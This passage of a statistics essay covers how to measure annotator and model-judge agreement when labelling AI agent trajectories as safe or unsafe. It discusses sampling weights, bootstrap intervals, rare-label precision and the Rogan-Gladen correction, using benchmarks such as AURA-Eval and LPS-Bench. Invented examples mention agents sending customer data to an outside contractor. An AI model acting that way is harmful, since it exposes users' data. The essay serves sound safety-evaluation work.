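| Only first annotator | 10 | 1 | 11 | 59 |
| Only second annotator | 10 | 1 | 11 | 59 |
| Both safe | 90 | 198 | 288 | 9,792 |
| Total | 200 | 200 | 400 | 10,000 |

Each count in the weighted column is the unflagged count times 49, plus the flagged count. The usual formula then gives a kappa of 0.85 for the raw sample (Po = 0.945, Pe = 0.6225) and 0.60 after weighting (Po = 0.9882, Pe = 0.9706).

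The 0.60 is an estimate of what kappa would have been if the annotators had labelled all 10,000 trajectories. The 0.85 applies to a sample in which a quarter of the labels are unsafe only because the team chose to label 200 trajectories from each group.

The general method, set out in *On the agreement between bibliometrics and peer review* (Baccini, Barabesi and De Nicolao, 2018), is to weight each item by 1 divided by its probability of entering the sample and use the weighted shares in the ordinary formula for kappa. These sampling weights are separate from the penalties in weighted kappa. The paper uses both, and a study of severity grades can do the same. If every item had the same chance of selection, the sampling weights cancel and the raw kappa needs no correction.

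The weighted estimate is fragile. Almost all of the fall from 0.85 to 0.60 rests on how heavily two disagreements count, one for each annotator, among the unflagged trajectories. Keeping the flagged group as it is and changing only the number of those disagreements gives:

| Disagreements among the 200 unflagged | Raw kappa | Weighted kappa |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
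| 2 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.44 |

One careless label could change the weighted figure by more than 0.1 but would barely change the raw kappa. That stability doesn't make the raw kappa a better estimate, because it measures a different quantity. A study should report both coefficients and the cell counts for each group, so that readers can see how few labels the weighted one depends on.

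Labelling more unflagged trajectories makes kappa less sensitive to a single disagreement. With 1,000 of them and ten disagreements split evenly, each trajectory would count 9.8 times. Kappa would again be 0.60, but one fewer disagreement would raise it by only 0.02.

A team can label fewer trajectories twice by dividing the sample more finely. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which looks for records of pregnancy and fetal harm in police crash reports, oversamples reports to which its model gave an intermediate probability and draws at random from those with probabilities near 0 or 1. A team could likewise oversample trajectories that its filter nearly flagged. These probably include most of the disputes outside the flagged group, and because there are few such trajectories, each dispute would carry a modest weight. The team would still need to sample some trajectories that the filter scored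 as clearly safe, to check whether the filter was right.

### What is lost when only flagged cases are labelled

If the team in the example skipped the unflagged trajectories to avoid reading 200 harmless logs, it would have only the first column, with a kappa of 0.80 and a positive agreement of 0.90.

Before weighting, neither kappa nor positive agreement describes the full set of runs. Kappa's estimate of how often flags would coincide by chance depends on the "both safe" cell, and 9,702 of the estimated 9,792 trajectories in that cell come from the unflagged group. Positive agreement doesn't use that cell, but it uses the disagreements, and 98 of the estimated 118 are also in the unflagged group. Weighting lowers positive agreement from 0.90 to 0.60.

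The team would also learn nothing about unsafe trajectories the filter had missed. Even the random 200 give limited information about these. If 49 of the 9,800 were plainly unsafe, a sample of 200 would contain one on average, but more than a third of such samples would contain none. If the sample had contained one and both annotators had labelled it unsafe, the estimate of shared unsafe cases would have risen from 90 to 139, and kappa from 0.60 to about 0.70, assuming the two disagreements remained.

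The crash-report study handles this with two separate estimates. It uses the labels on its screen's hits to estimate how often a hit is correct, then adds an estimate of the cases the screen missed. *Counting the Uncounted* also warns that one chance observation can change a yearly rate severalfold when the rate is based on a handful of positives.

Some studies instead report error rates within each class, such as the share of unsafe actions that a model judge catches. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out that adding defects to a sample leaves these rates unchanged, which holds if the added defects are typical. A filter probably finds the most blatant unsafe actions first, and a judge that catches 95% of those may do much worse on the ones the filter missed.

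### Leaving out the difficult items

Removing unclear cases before measuring agreement is also a form of selection, and it is easier to overlook because it looks like data cleaning.

Baccini and colleagues reanalysed an Italian government agency's test of whether citation-based scores for journal articles agreed with peer review. The agency sampled 9,199 articles but left about 1,600 out of its agreement figures because its formula for combining citations and journal rankings gave them no clear score. Weighted kappa was 0.34 without these articles and 0.23 when the reanalysis included them and gave them no credit for agreement.

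The lower figure is pessimistic, since a missing score is not necessarily a disagreement with the reviewers. But the higher figure covers only the articles that the formula could score. Baccini and colleagues suspect that these articles were also easier for the reviewers to judge, which seems likely but would need a second set of reviews to confirm.

An agreement study of agent trajectories can fairly exclude cases that no one will need to label later. For example, if a benchmark permanently removes scenarios with ambiguous instructions, its agreement study can exclude them too. If annotators or model judges will keep encountering such scenarios, the study should include them, perhaps with "unclear" as a separate label.

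### How *AURA-Eval* chose its sample

*AURA-Eval* uses a fixed unit of labelling and a deliberately mixed sample. It cuts existing trajectories just after a risk appears, or just before the agent acts on it, and prompts the tested model for its next thought and action. Annotators therefore judge one response at a known point and don't have to decide where in a long log the problem began.

They rated risk detection on four levels, from no recognition of the risk in the agent's reasoning to an explicit prediction of harm. They also sorted actions into six types, including carrying out the request, asking for confirmation and refusing, and labelled actions as safe or unsafe.

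The sample was stratified to cover every label for each of the three judgments, and to include items on which a panel of five model judges was unanimous, reached a majority or tied. Three people from a pool of six labelled each item independently, without seeing the judges' labels.

| Judgment | Items | All three agree | Two agree | None agree | Percent agreement | Alpha |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
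| Risk detection | 82 | 41 | 34 | 7 | 63.8% | 0.512 |
| Action type | 77 | 54 | 19 | 4 | 78.4% | 0.729 |
| Action safety | 84 | 70 | 14 | 0 | 88.9% | 0.759 |

Percent agreement here is the average share of agreeing pairs, as in Fleiss' kappa.

The alpha of 0.759 for action safety is fairly good, but it applies only to this sample. The counts give exactly this alpha if 90 of the 252 human labels, or 36%, were the rarer label. So at least 36% of the labels were unsafe, whereas the model judges found that the four agents in the sample acted unsafely on only 17% to 24% of the full benchmark. Either the sample contained extra unsafe actions or the humans were considerably stricter than the model judges.

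Extra unsafe actions would tend to raise alpha. Including actions on which five model judges disagree probably lowers it, because people are likely to disagree on them too. Human agreement within each group of items and each group's share of the benchmark would show which effect is larger, but the published figures break human agreement down only by type of judgment.

The mix of unanimous and split items in the sample affects how often the judges match humans. On action safety, the panel's most common label matched the final human label for 37 of the 38 items on which the judges were unanimous, but only 29 of the 46 on which they were split. The overall match rate was 66 of 84, or 78.6%, in a sample where the judges were split on more than half the items. If, hypothetically, they were unanimous on 80% of all the benchmark's actions, the weighted match rate would be about 90%.

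When the panel split, its majority was right on 29 of 46 items (63%), which is not much better than a coin toss on a yes/no question, so human labels are most useful there. The unanimous items still need some checking because all five judges can be wrong together, as they were on 1 of 38.

All these alphas use the nominal distance. Risk detection has ordered levels, so an ordinal alpha might be higher than the nominal 0.512, depending on how far apart the labels were in the 34 partial disagreements and 7 three-way splits. *AURA-Eval* uses risk detection only as a diagnostic and bases its main results on the other two judgments, which is sensible whether or not the ordinal alpha is higher.

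The study also reports an overall alpha of 0.742 for all 243 items, which is probably too high. It matches a calculation that pools all 12 labels from the three judgments, so chance disagreement includes pairs such as "refusal" and "unsafe" that could never have been alternatives for the same item. Comparing labels only within each judgment would give about 0.65. The study notes that 0.742 exceeds 0.667, a common minimum for tentative conclusions, but 0.65 would fall below it. The alphas for action type and action safety each exceed that minimum.

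These figures exclude eight sampled items, seven of them from action type. Four came from scenarios with no clear user request, which were later removed from the benchmark. The other four had more than one defensible label, three of them for action type. Excluding those three is harder to justify, because agents will presumably keep producing actions that fit two categories. Even if all three annotators had disagreed on each of these items, percent agreement for action type would have fallen only from 78.4% to 75.4%.

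## How many unsafe cases a reliability study needs

The precision of an agreement coefficient for a rare label depends on how many trajectories the annotators flag, and hardly at all on how many they read. If 1% of trajectories are unsafe, a random sample of 200 contains two unsafe ones on average, and 13% of such samples contain none (0.99²⁰⁰ = 0.13). In this invented sample of 200, only two trajectories get a flag from anyone:

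| The two flagged trajectories | Percent agreement | Kappa |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both annotators flag both | 100% | 1 |
| Both flag one, and only one annotator flags the other | 99.5% | 0.66 |
| Each annotator flags a different one | 99% | −0.005 |

Each row differs from the next by a single label, so one careless label could lower a perfect kappa to 0.66, and a second could leave the raters in total disagreement about what is unsafe.

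### Standard errors

A standard error is the typical amount by which an estimate would vary if a team repeated its study on new random samples of the same size. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate.

Gwet derived a general standard error for Fleiss' kappa in 2020. With two annotators and a rare label, it works for Cohen's kappa too. Each item *i* gets a value

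kᵢ = [aᵢ − Pe − 2(1 − kappa)(eᵢ − Pe)] / (1 − Pe),

where aᵢ is the share of annotator pairs that agree on the item, and eᵢ is the average, over the labels the item received, of how common each label is in the whole study. The average of the kᵢ is kappa itself. For *n* items, the standard error is the square root of

Σ(kᵢ − kappa)² / [n(n − 1)].

In the rare table (10 shared flags, 10 flags by each annotator alone, 970 trajectories that both call safe), kᵢ is 25.5 for a shared flag, −12.5 for an unshared one and 0.50 for a trajectory both call safe. Kappa is 0.49, close to the value for the safe trajectories, so those 970 contribute only about 0.001% of the sum of squares and the other 30 contribute the rest. The standard error is 0.098 and the interval is 0.30 to 0.68. The balanced table also has 1,000 trajectories and 98% agreement, but its standard error is 0.009. Adding 9,000 harmless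 trajectories to the rare table would hardly narrow its interval.

A formula published by Fleiss and two co-authors in 1979 can make the interval look much narrower. It was designed to test whether annotators agree beyond chance, and it is valid only when they don't. Gwet found in 2020 that SPSS and an R package still used it to measure precision. In his simulation, with seven raters and a true kappa of 0.56, 95% intervals from the 1979 formula contained the true value only 56% to 60% of the time, compared with 93% to 95% for intervals from his own formula.

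With two annotators and two labels, the 1979 standard error reduces to 1/√n, so it does not depend on how rare the label is. For the rare table it is 0.032, a third of the correct value.

Gwet's simulation used five equally common labels, and his formula is unreliable when there are very few flags. For the sample of 200 with one shared flag and one unshared, the standard error is 0.32 and the interval is 0.04 to 1.29, although kappa cannot exceed 1. For the sample with two unshared flags, the standard error is 0.004 and the interval is −0.012 to 0.002, which is implausibly narrow for two flags. The formula assumes that kappa is roughly normally distributed across samples, which requires many flagged trajectories, however large the sample is.

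*Cohen's Kappa Paradoxes Make Sample Size Calculation Impossible*, from Gwet's firm AgreeStat, argues that nobody can plan a study around kappa because, however many items two raters label, some pattern of ratings gives a standard error above 0.31. The bound looks right, but one pattern that reaches it has only two flagged trajectories, one flagged by both raters and the other by just one. A random sample of 100,000 trajectories would produce so few if unsafe actions were almost nonexistent, whereas in an ordinary study the number of flags grows with the sample and the standard error shrinks. A team can plan a study around kappa as long as it plans the number of flagged trajectories.

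### The bootstrap

The bootstrap reuses the sample to estimate how much a coefficient varies between samples. For a sample of 200 trajectories, a program draws 200 at random with replacement, so some appear several times and others not at all. Each drawn trajectory keeps all its annotators' labels. The program calculates kappa for this resample and repeats the process a thousand times or more. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the resulting kappas are the ends of the 95% confidence interval.

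Zapf, Castell and colleagues tested this in *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data* (2016), using simulated data with 50 to 200 items and three to ten raters. The intervals contained the true value close to 95% of the time for both Fleiss' kappa and alpha, and came closest with 200 items. Intervals from the older large-sample formula contained it too rarely, even with 1,000 items. But the simulated label probabilities ranged from 0.1 to 0.5, so the results provide little evidence about a label that applies to 1% of items.

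With one shared flag and one unshared among 200 trajectories, the possible resamples are easy to work out:

| Flagged trajectories in the resample | Share of resamples | Kappa |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only the shared one | 23% | 1 |
| Only the unshared one | 23% | 0 |
| Both | 40% | between 0 and 1 |
| Neither | 13% | undefined |

The interval is therefore 0 to 1, which at least reflects the uncertainty. The bootstrap does worse when neither flag is shared, because no resample can then contain a shared flag, and the interval runs from about −0.01 to 0.

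The interval also depends on how the program handles resamples in which kappa is undefined. Suppose both annotators had flagged the same two trajectories. Kappa would be 1 in every resample with a flag and undefined in the other 13%. Dropping the undefined resamples gives an interval of 1 to 1, while counting them as 0 gives an interval of 0 to 1. The second choice has some precedent, because Krippendorff (2006), in *Bootstrapping Distributions for Krippendorff's Alpha for coding predefined units*, defines alpha as 0 when the labels have no variance. But he also advises against bootstrapping when alpha is exactly 1, when the labels do not vary, or when only one label differs from the rest.

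Undefined resamples contain no information about agreement on unsafe actions, so it is better to drop them and report how many there were. With F flagged trajectories in a large sample, the undefined share is about e^−F, or 13% for two flags, 5% for three and 0.7% for five. If more than one or two percent of resamples are undefined, the study probably has too few flags for a meaningful bootstrap interval.

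Some software for alpha uses Krippendorff's own method, which resamples pairs of labels instead of whole items and keeps the expected disagreement fixed. Zapf and colleagues found that this method's 95% intervals contained the true value only about 60% of the time with 100 items. One likely reason is that pairs from the same item are not independent. In Hayes and Krippendorff's newspaper example, the interval of 0.71 to 0.81 around an alpha of 0.76 is probably too narrow, because it comes from 239 pairs of labels on only 40 articles.

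Krippendorff announced a new version of the method in a mailing-list post, *Krippendorff's alpha bootstrapping implementation* (2016), after a student found an oddity in the results for very sparse data. The new version still draws pairs and holds the expected disagreement constant. Drawing pairs is not a problem with two annotators, because each item has only one pair. Holding the expected disagreement constant still matters for a rare label, because a resample with fewer flags should have a lower expected disagreement. On the rare table, holding it constant would raise the standard error from 0.098 to about 0.11.

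*Toward improved inference for Krippendorff's Alpha agreement coefficient* (Hughes, 2022) recommends the jackknife instead, which leaves out one item at a time and measures how much alpha changes. The paper reports that the jackknife gives much better intervals than the customary bootstrap. But the jackknife can't make up for having too few unsafe cases either. In the sample with one shared flag and one unshared flag, alpha is 0.66. It falls to 0 if the item with the shared flag is left out and rises to 1 if the item with the unshared flag is left out.

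### Planning around the flagged trajectories

For a rare label it is simpler to calculate an interval from the flagged trajectories alone. Let *m* be the number that at least one of two annotators flags, and *s* the share of those that both flag. Then

positive agreement = 2s / (1 + s).

Since *s* is an ordinary proportion, it can have a Wilson interval, a standard interval for proportions that stays between 0 and 1 and works tolerably with small counts:

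[s + z²/2m ± z √(s(1 − s)/m + z²/4m²)] / (1 + z²/m), with z = 1.96.

Applying the formula for positive agreement to the two ends gives its interval. For the two-flag samples, the interval is 0.17 to 0.95 with one shared flag and 0 to 0.79 with none. Both intervals are very wide, as they should be with so few flags.

Suppose a team expects the annotators to share half of the trajectories that either one flags, so that positive agreement is 0.67. These are the intervals it can expect:

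| Flagged by at least one | Flagged by both | Interval for positive agreement | Trajectories to label if 2% get a flag | If 10% get a flag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 5 | 0.38 to 0.87 | 500 | 100 |
| 30 | 15 | 0.50 to 0.80 | 1,500 | 300 |
| 60 | 30 | 0.55 to 0.77 | 3,000 | 600 |
| 120 | 60 | 0.58 to 0.74 | 6,000 | 1,200 |

Thirty flagged trajectories are enough to tell fairly good agreement from very poor agreement, but not to tell a coefficient of 0.6 from one of 0.7. Halving the width of the confidence interval takes about four times as many flagged trajectories.

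These totals yield the target number of flags only on average. At a rate of 2%, a sample of 1,500 could easily contain anywhere from 20 to 41 flagged trajectories. A team that wants to be 97% sure of at least 30 should plan for about 2,100. It could also keep adding random trajectories until it has 30 flags, which is fair as long as the decision to stop depends on the number of flags and not on how well the raters' labels match. Oversampling suspicious trajectories would reduce the number to read, but the sampling weights add uncertainty.

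### Runs of the same task

All these calculations treat flagged trajectories as independent, but often they are not. A benchmark usually runs several agents on each task, and if the task's instructions are unclear about whether the agent may email a client, two annotators will probably disagree about every run in which an agent emails one.

Suppose the 30 flagged trajectories in the rare table are five runs each of six tasks. Both annotators flag every run of two tasks, only the first annotator flags every run of another two, and only the second flags every run of the last two. Positive agreement is still 0.50. Treating the trajectories as independent gives an interval of 0.32 to 0.68. But the annotators effectively made six judgments and agreed on two, which widens the interval for positive agreement to 0.18 to 0.82.

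A bootstrap can account for the dependence between runs of the same task by resampling whole tasks instead of single trajectories. For step labels, it should resample whole trajectories, or whole tasks if each task has several runs. The number of tasks with a flag then limits precision, so 30 flagged runs from 30 tasks give a much more precise estimate than 30 flagged runs from six tasks. For a fixed amount of annotation, a team should probably choose more tasks and fewer runs of each.

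*Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, the May 2026 study of phone-use agents, uses a bootstrap that resamples whole cases in this way. Each case is a risky moment, and the study tests eight models on the same 700 cases, so two sampled outputs can come from the same case. The researchers sampled 200 outputs, 40 of them borderline, and obtained labels from both human experts for 198. The experts labeled outputs as safe, unsafe or a failure to do anything useful.

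The experts agreed on 86.1% of the 158 representative outputs, with a kappa of 0.781 (interval 0.685 to 0.866), and on 85.0% of the 40 borderline ones, with a kappa of 0.748 (interval 0.570 to 0.910). For all 198 outputs, the interval for kappa was 0.689 to 0.853. The interval for the borderline outputs is far too wide to show that they are no harder to label, despite the small gap between the two kappas.

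Clustering seems to have made little difference here, probably because a sample of 200 outputs from 700 cases seldom includes the same case many times. A rough calculation that treats the 158 outputs as independent gives an interval about 0.17 wide, compared with 0.18 in the study.

The experts also used the three labels fairly evenly. The published agreement and kappa imply a Pe of about 0.36, close to the 0.33 that perfectly even use would give. So the interval shows how precise an estimate from 158 items can be when no label is rare. If the sample resembled the full benchmark, where the models took the unsafe action 21% of the time on average, about 34 of the 158 outputs were unsafe. An interval for the unsafe label alone would probably be somewhat wider.

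### Verbal scales and thresholds

Many studies turn kappa into a word. The usual scale comes from Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*:

| Kappa | Strength of agreement |
| --- | --- |
| Below 0 | Poor |
| 0 to 0.20 | Slight |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | Fair |
| 0.41 to 0.60 | Moderate |
| 0.61 to 0.80 | Substantial |
| 0.81 to 1 | Almost perfect |

Landis and Koch introduced the bands to keep their wording consistent when discussing one example. They called the divisions "clearly arbitrary" and claimed only that the bands were useful benchmarks for that example. In it, two neurologists sorted 149 patients from Winnipeg and 69 from New Orleans into four classes, from certain multiple sclerosis to doubtful or none. Each neurologist assigned every class to at least 7% of the patients in each group, so the example had no rare label.

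Here too, the verbal label for kappa depends on the weights. The neurologists put 43% of the Winnipeg patients in the same class, which gives a kappa of 0.21, or "fair". With weights that count neighbouring classes as agreement, Landis and Koch got a kappa of 0.60 for the same diagnoses, at the top of "moderate".

Krippendorff's limits come from content analysis, the systematic coding of texts and broadcasts. He suggests an alpha of 0.80 as the minimum for acceptable data, and researchers commonly treat 0.667 as the minimum for tentative conclusions. Hayes and Krippendorff justify such a minimum on the grounds that the remaining errors must be tolerable in the analysis that will use the data. They consider it irrelevant whether annotators do better than chance. Their argument is a good reason to have a minimum, but it also means that the right one varies with the analysis. In *Assessing agreement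 using Cohen's kappa*, what counts as good agreement likewise depends on how the assessment will be used.

The choice of distance can also change whether a study meets these limits. For the 40 newspaper articles, alpha is 0.48 with the nominal distance, 0.76 with the ordinal distance and 0.66 with the ratio distance, which measures differences relative to the size of the scores. Only the ordinal value meets the 0.667 limit. In a case study by Zapf and colleagues, four pathologists assessed 50 breast-cancer biopsies, and switching from nominal to ordinal alpha raised the coefficient by 15% to 50%.

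Base rates and the number of grades have similar effects. In the earlier example, agreement between the annotators with fixed error rates would drop from "substantial" at a base rate of 50% to "fair" at 1%. For the two annotators with correlated impressions of severity, unweighted kappa would drop from "moderate" with two grades to "fair" with four. If a team used 0.667 as the pass mark in all these cases, whether it passed would often depend more on its sample and scale than on its annotators.

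A fixed minimum also creates a problem when a guideline allows two readings. Menzner and Leidner recommend keeping such disagreement for later analysis instead of hiding it behind a threshold. A team under pressure to reach 0.80 could easily do so by telling annotators to label the doubtful cases safe.

If a team needs a minimum, it should set one for its own purpose before labelling and compare it with the interval, not just the estimate. In the phone-use study, the representative sample's kappa of 0.781 is "substantial", but its interval includes 0.80 and extends into "almost perfect". The borderline sample's interval overlaps three bands. Hayes and Krippendorff's software reports the estimated probability that the true alpha is below a chosen minimum. For the newspaper articles, that probability is about 1% for a minimum of 0.70 and 95% for 0.80, although these figures have the same weakness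 as the interval they come from.

Showing that agreement on a rare label exceeds 0.80 requires many flagged trajectories. If the observed positive agreement is 0.90, about 40 are enough to put the lower end of its interval above 0.80. If it is 0.85, about 160 are needed, which at a 2% flag rate means labelling 8,000 trajectories twice.

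## What agreement does not show about accuracy

A high coefficient with a narrow interval shows that annotators label consistently with one another (reliability), but not that their labels are correct (validity).

Suppose that 40 of 1,000 trajectories are unsafe under the rule a team meant to write. (This and later examples that name no study are invented.) In 20 of them, the agent sent customer data to an outside contractor, but the two annotators' trainer told them to count contractors as staff. Both annotators flag the other 20 and nothing else. Their kappa is 1, even though each missed half of the unsafe trajectories.

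If a yes/no label has one right answer, exactly one of the two annotators is wrong on each disputed item, so the 20 disputes in the rare table mean at least 20 errors. Agreement does not rule out more errors, because both annotators could be wrong on every item where they agree.

### How annotators come to share a mistake

High agreement is good evidence of accuracy if annotators make their mistakes independently. Two people who each miss 10% of unsafe actions for unrelated reasons will both miss only 1% of them. Shared training or a shared rubric removes that independence.

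In *LPS-Bench*, the benchmark for computer-use agents, a language-model pipeline wrote a safety criterion for each case and human experts reviewed it. Two annotators and the model judge then applied the same criterion to each trajectory. One of the nine risk types counts a plan as unsafe if it wastes time or computing resources. Someone who thinks waste is not a safety failure would reject many of that type's unsafe labels, however well the annotators agreed. The developers have since revised some criteria in the public release and warn that such changes can affect results.

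Model judges can also share mistakes because they resemble each other or read the same prompt. In Owiredu-Ashley's severity study, judges from three companies all gave the escalation chains the same grade, which was wrong under the program's rules. In *AURA-Eval*, five judges agreed on the wrong answer for one of 38 items.

A judge that always preferred the first of two responses would agree with itself perfectly on repeated runs, despite being biased. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested model judges that pick the better of two chat responses, and showed them each pair in both orders. A neutral judge would choose the first response half the time. Qwen 3 8B's rate differed from that by 19 percentage points, yet its test–retest reliability (its agreement with itself on repeated runs) was 0.992, the highest in the study. Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate differed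 by 12.5 points, and its reliability was 0.988.

### Checking a judge against a reference

Many studies treat one set of labels, usually a human consensus, as the correct answer and check a model judge against it. The two sides then have different roles, and the usual measures reflect that. Here the first annotator in the rare table serves as the reference and the second as the judge:

| Measure | Definition | Rare table |
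| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitivity, or recall | Share of unsafe items that the judge flags | 10/20 = 0.50 |
| Specificity | Share of safe items that the judge passes | 970/980 = 0.99 |
| Precision | Share of the judge's flags that are correct | 10/20 = 0.50 |
| Balanced accuracy | Average of sensitivity and specificity | 0.74 |

Sensitivity and precision are the two shares behind positive agreement, under new names.

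Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) argue in *Balanced Accuracy* that kappa and alpha are the wrong measures for choosing a judge, because they measure consistency with another source of labels, while a judge needs to match the truth. They say correcting for chance is irrelevant if the truth is known. They also object that kappa and alpha change with the base rate.

Their alternative follows from what the judge is for, which is comparing how often different models misbehave. As before, with *s* for sensitivity, *f* for the false-alarm rate (1 minus specificity) and π for the true rate of violations, the judge reports a rate of

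p = sπ + f(1 − π).

The difference between two models' reported rates is *s* − *f* times the difference between their true rates. This factor is Youden's J, which equals sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. Balanced accuracy is (J + 1) / 2, so it ranks judges in the same order as J.

Collot and colleagues give an example with 1,000 responses, 83 of them violations. The kappas below are calculated from their counts.

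| | Judge A | Judge B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitivity | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Specificity | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Precision | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Kappa | 0.38 | 0.42 |

Judge A scores higher on balanced accuracy and Judge B scores higher on kappa, but the two measures are more closely related than the argument suggests. If a judge flags as many items as the reference does, kappa equals J, as in the rare table, where both are 0.49. The measures differ here mainly because Judge A flags 196 responses when only 83 are violations.

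Whether Judge A is better depends on how common violations are. Judge A preserves more of the difference between two models, but its extra false alarms add noise. At a violation rate of 8.3%, detecting a small difference would take almost the same number of responses with either judge. At 1%, it would take about 11% more responses with Judge A than with Judge B.

Balanced accuracy weights sensitivity and specificity equally. With 10 unsafe trajectories in 1,000, losing one percentage point of specificity adds about ten false alarms, while losing one point of sensitivity adds an average of 0.1 missed cases. The earlier annotators who catch 90% of unsafe trajectories and pass 98% of safe ones have a balanced accuracy of 0.94 at every base rate, including those where most of their flags are wrong. Collot and colleagues acknowledge that a judge with higher balanced accuracy can have lower precision,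 and they recommend also looking at the individual error rates.

They also ran 100,000 simulated comparisons, in which selecting by balanced accuracy identified the best of three judges 75% of the time, compared with 68% for plain accuracy and 62% for F1 (positive agreement). But the simulations didn't include kappa or alpha, so they have only their argument against those two statistics, not simulation results. Norman and colleagues instead recommend kappa or alpha as the main figure to report for a judge.

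### When the reference is uncertain

The argument for balanced accuracy assumes that the reference is correct. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) state the same assumption in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, where they take human disagreement to be either absent or settled by a fixed procedure. But such a procedure gives an answer for every disagreement, and that answer can be wrong.

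The Pinterest paper *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) found that a majority vote of three human reviewers differed measurably from a single review. A judge's score would therefore depend partly on which type of human label it was tested against.

The effect can be large when unsafe actions are rare. Suppose a team tests a perfect judge against one of the earlier annotators, who has 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity, on 1,000 trajectories at a base rate of 1%. The judge flags the 10 unsafe trajectories. The annotator flags 29, of which only 9 are unsafe, so the judge's measured sensitivity is 31% and its balanced accuracy is 0.66. At a base rate of 50%, its balanced accuracy would be 0.94. Balanced accuracy therefore also changes with the base rate when the reference contains errors.

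A majority vote of three such annotators would raise the judge's measured sensitivity at the 1% base rate to 89%, provided that their mistakes were independent. If all three had learned the same wrong rule, the majority label would be wrong wherever that rule was. The perfect judge would then score lower than a judge that followed the same wrong rule, because its correct labels would be counted as errors when they differed from the vote.

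The difference between agreement and accuracy depends partly on how much evidence supports the reference. Researchers can measure a judge's accuracy by checking it against records of what the agent did, such as whether a file left the company. If they check it against one person's reading of an ambiguous log, they are measuring agreement, even if they call the result sensitivity.

### Dropped disagreements in *LPS-Bench*

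A study can make its reference more certain by leaving out the items on which the humans disagreed. *LPS-Bench* used 216 double-labelled trajectories, 72 from each of three agents, covering all nine risk types. The annotators did not see the judge's verdicts. They disagreed on six trajectories, which the study excluded because they have no clear reference label. On the remaining 210, the judge, DeepSeek-R1, matched the humans on 202 (96.2%).

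That is a fair reason, and the study describes the result as agreement with unambiguous human judgments. But items on which two people disagree are probably also harder than average for a judge, so removing them would raise its match rate. If someone had adjudicated the six removed items, the judge's match rate over all 216 would have been between 93.5% and 96.3%.

Dropping them also makes the judge look nearly as consistent with the humans as the humans are with each other. The judge's 96.2% is close to the 97.2% of trajectories on which the two humans agreed, but the two figures cover different items. Over all 216 trajectories, the judge matched only 93.5% to 94.9% of the individual human labels.

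Six exclusions out of 216 can't change the overall match rate much, but a few exclusions can matter a lot for a rare label. In the rare table, dropping the disputed trajectories removes only 2% of the sample and leaves 10 unsafe ones, all clear enough for both annotators to flag. Suppose a judge catches 9 of these, for a sensitivity of 90%. If an adjudicator ruled that 10 of the 20 disputed trajectories were also unsafe, and the judge had caught 4 of those, its sensitivity would fall to 65%.

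In *LPS-Bench*, "safe" is probably the rarer label, since the three agents' results in the main experiment suggest that about two thirds of the sample was unsafe. The published figures don't show how many of the judge's eight errors were unsafe trajectories labeled safe, and this matters for the weakest agents. Llama-3.1-8B was safe in 2.8% of runs with adversarial users. If the judge wrongly labeled four of the roughly 140 unsafe trajectories in the sample as safe, an agent that was never safe would score about 2.9% at the same error rate.

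### How label errors change the unsafe rate

When 1% of actions are unsafe, the two annotators with 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity each flag 2.88% of actions, and only 31% of those flags are correct. Because both report about the same rate, readers could wrongly conclude that the rate is accurate.

Missed cases lower the reported unsafe rate and false alarms raise it. These errors cancel out when the true unsafe rate π equals f / (f + 1 − s), which is 16.7% for these annotators. The annotators overstate any true rate below 16.7% and understate any above it.

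When unsafe actions are rare, false alarms can distort their reported rate far more than misses can. Missing 10% of unsafe actions can lower the reported rate by at most a tenth, but false alarms can raise it to many times the true rate. Dobi and colleagues, who measure the share of content views that break a Pinterest policy, calculate that at a true rate of 0.1%, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% makes about half of all flags wrong. They therefore tune their model judge mainly to avoid false alarms, as long as it still catches enough violations.

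### The Rogan–Gladen correction

If *s* and *f* are known, the formula can be solved for the true rate:

π = (p − f) / (s − f).

Walter Rogan and Betsy Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and Lee and colleagues apply it to model judges. In the example, the correction gives (0.0288 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02) = 0.01, which is the true rate of 1%.

The correction uses a calibration set, a sample with trusted labels, to estimate *s* and *f*. The correction assumes that *s* is greater than *f* and that the judge makes errors at the same rates on the calibration set as on the runs being measured. The calibration set can contain a larger share of unsafe cases than the real runs, but those cases have to be typical of the unsafe cases in the real runs. If it contains only blatant violations, the estimate of *s* will be too high and the corrected rate too low.

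When the reported rate is close to the false-alarm rate, the correction subtracts two nearly equal numbers, so a small error in *f* can change the answer completely. Suppose the team estimates *f* from 200 trajectories known to be safe, and that the reported rate is 2.88% and the sensitivity 90%:

| False alarms among 200 safe trajectories | Estimated f | Corrected unsafe rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
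| 2 | 1% | 2.1% |
| 4 | 2% | 1.0% |
| 6 | 3% | −0.1% |

If the true false-alarm rate is 2%, any of these counts could easily occur. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) notes that the estimate turns negative, which is impossible for a proportion, whenever the reported rate is below the false-alarm rate.

Some studies replace negative estimates with zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this in its comparison of scientific peer reviews, where GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of comments made similar points. The correction changes any reported rate below 3.2%, the judge's false-alarm rate, to zero. That 3.2% is based on 3 false alarms in 94 pairs, with a 95% Wilson interval of about 1% to 9%. A corrected rate of zero may therefore mean only that the judge was too inaccurate to detect a small rate.

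Lee and colleagues give a formula for the uncertainty. With *n* runs, and a calibration set of m₀ safe and m₁ unsafe items, the squared standard error is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − π)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + π² s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s − f)².

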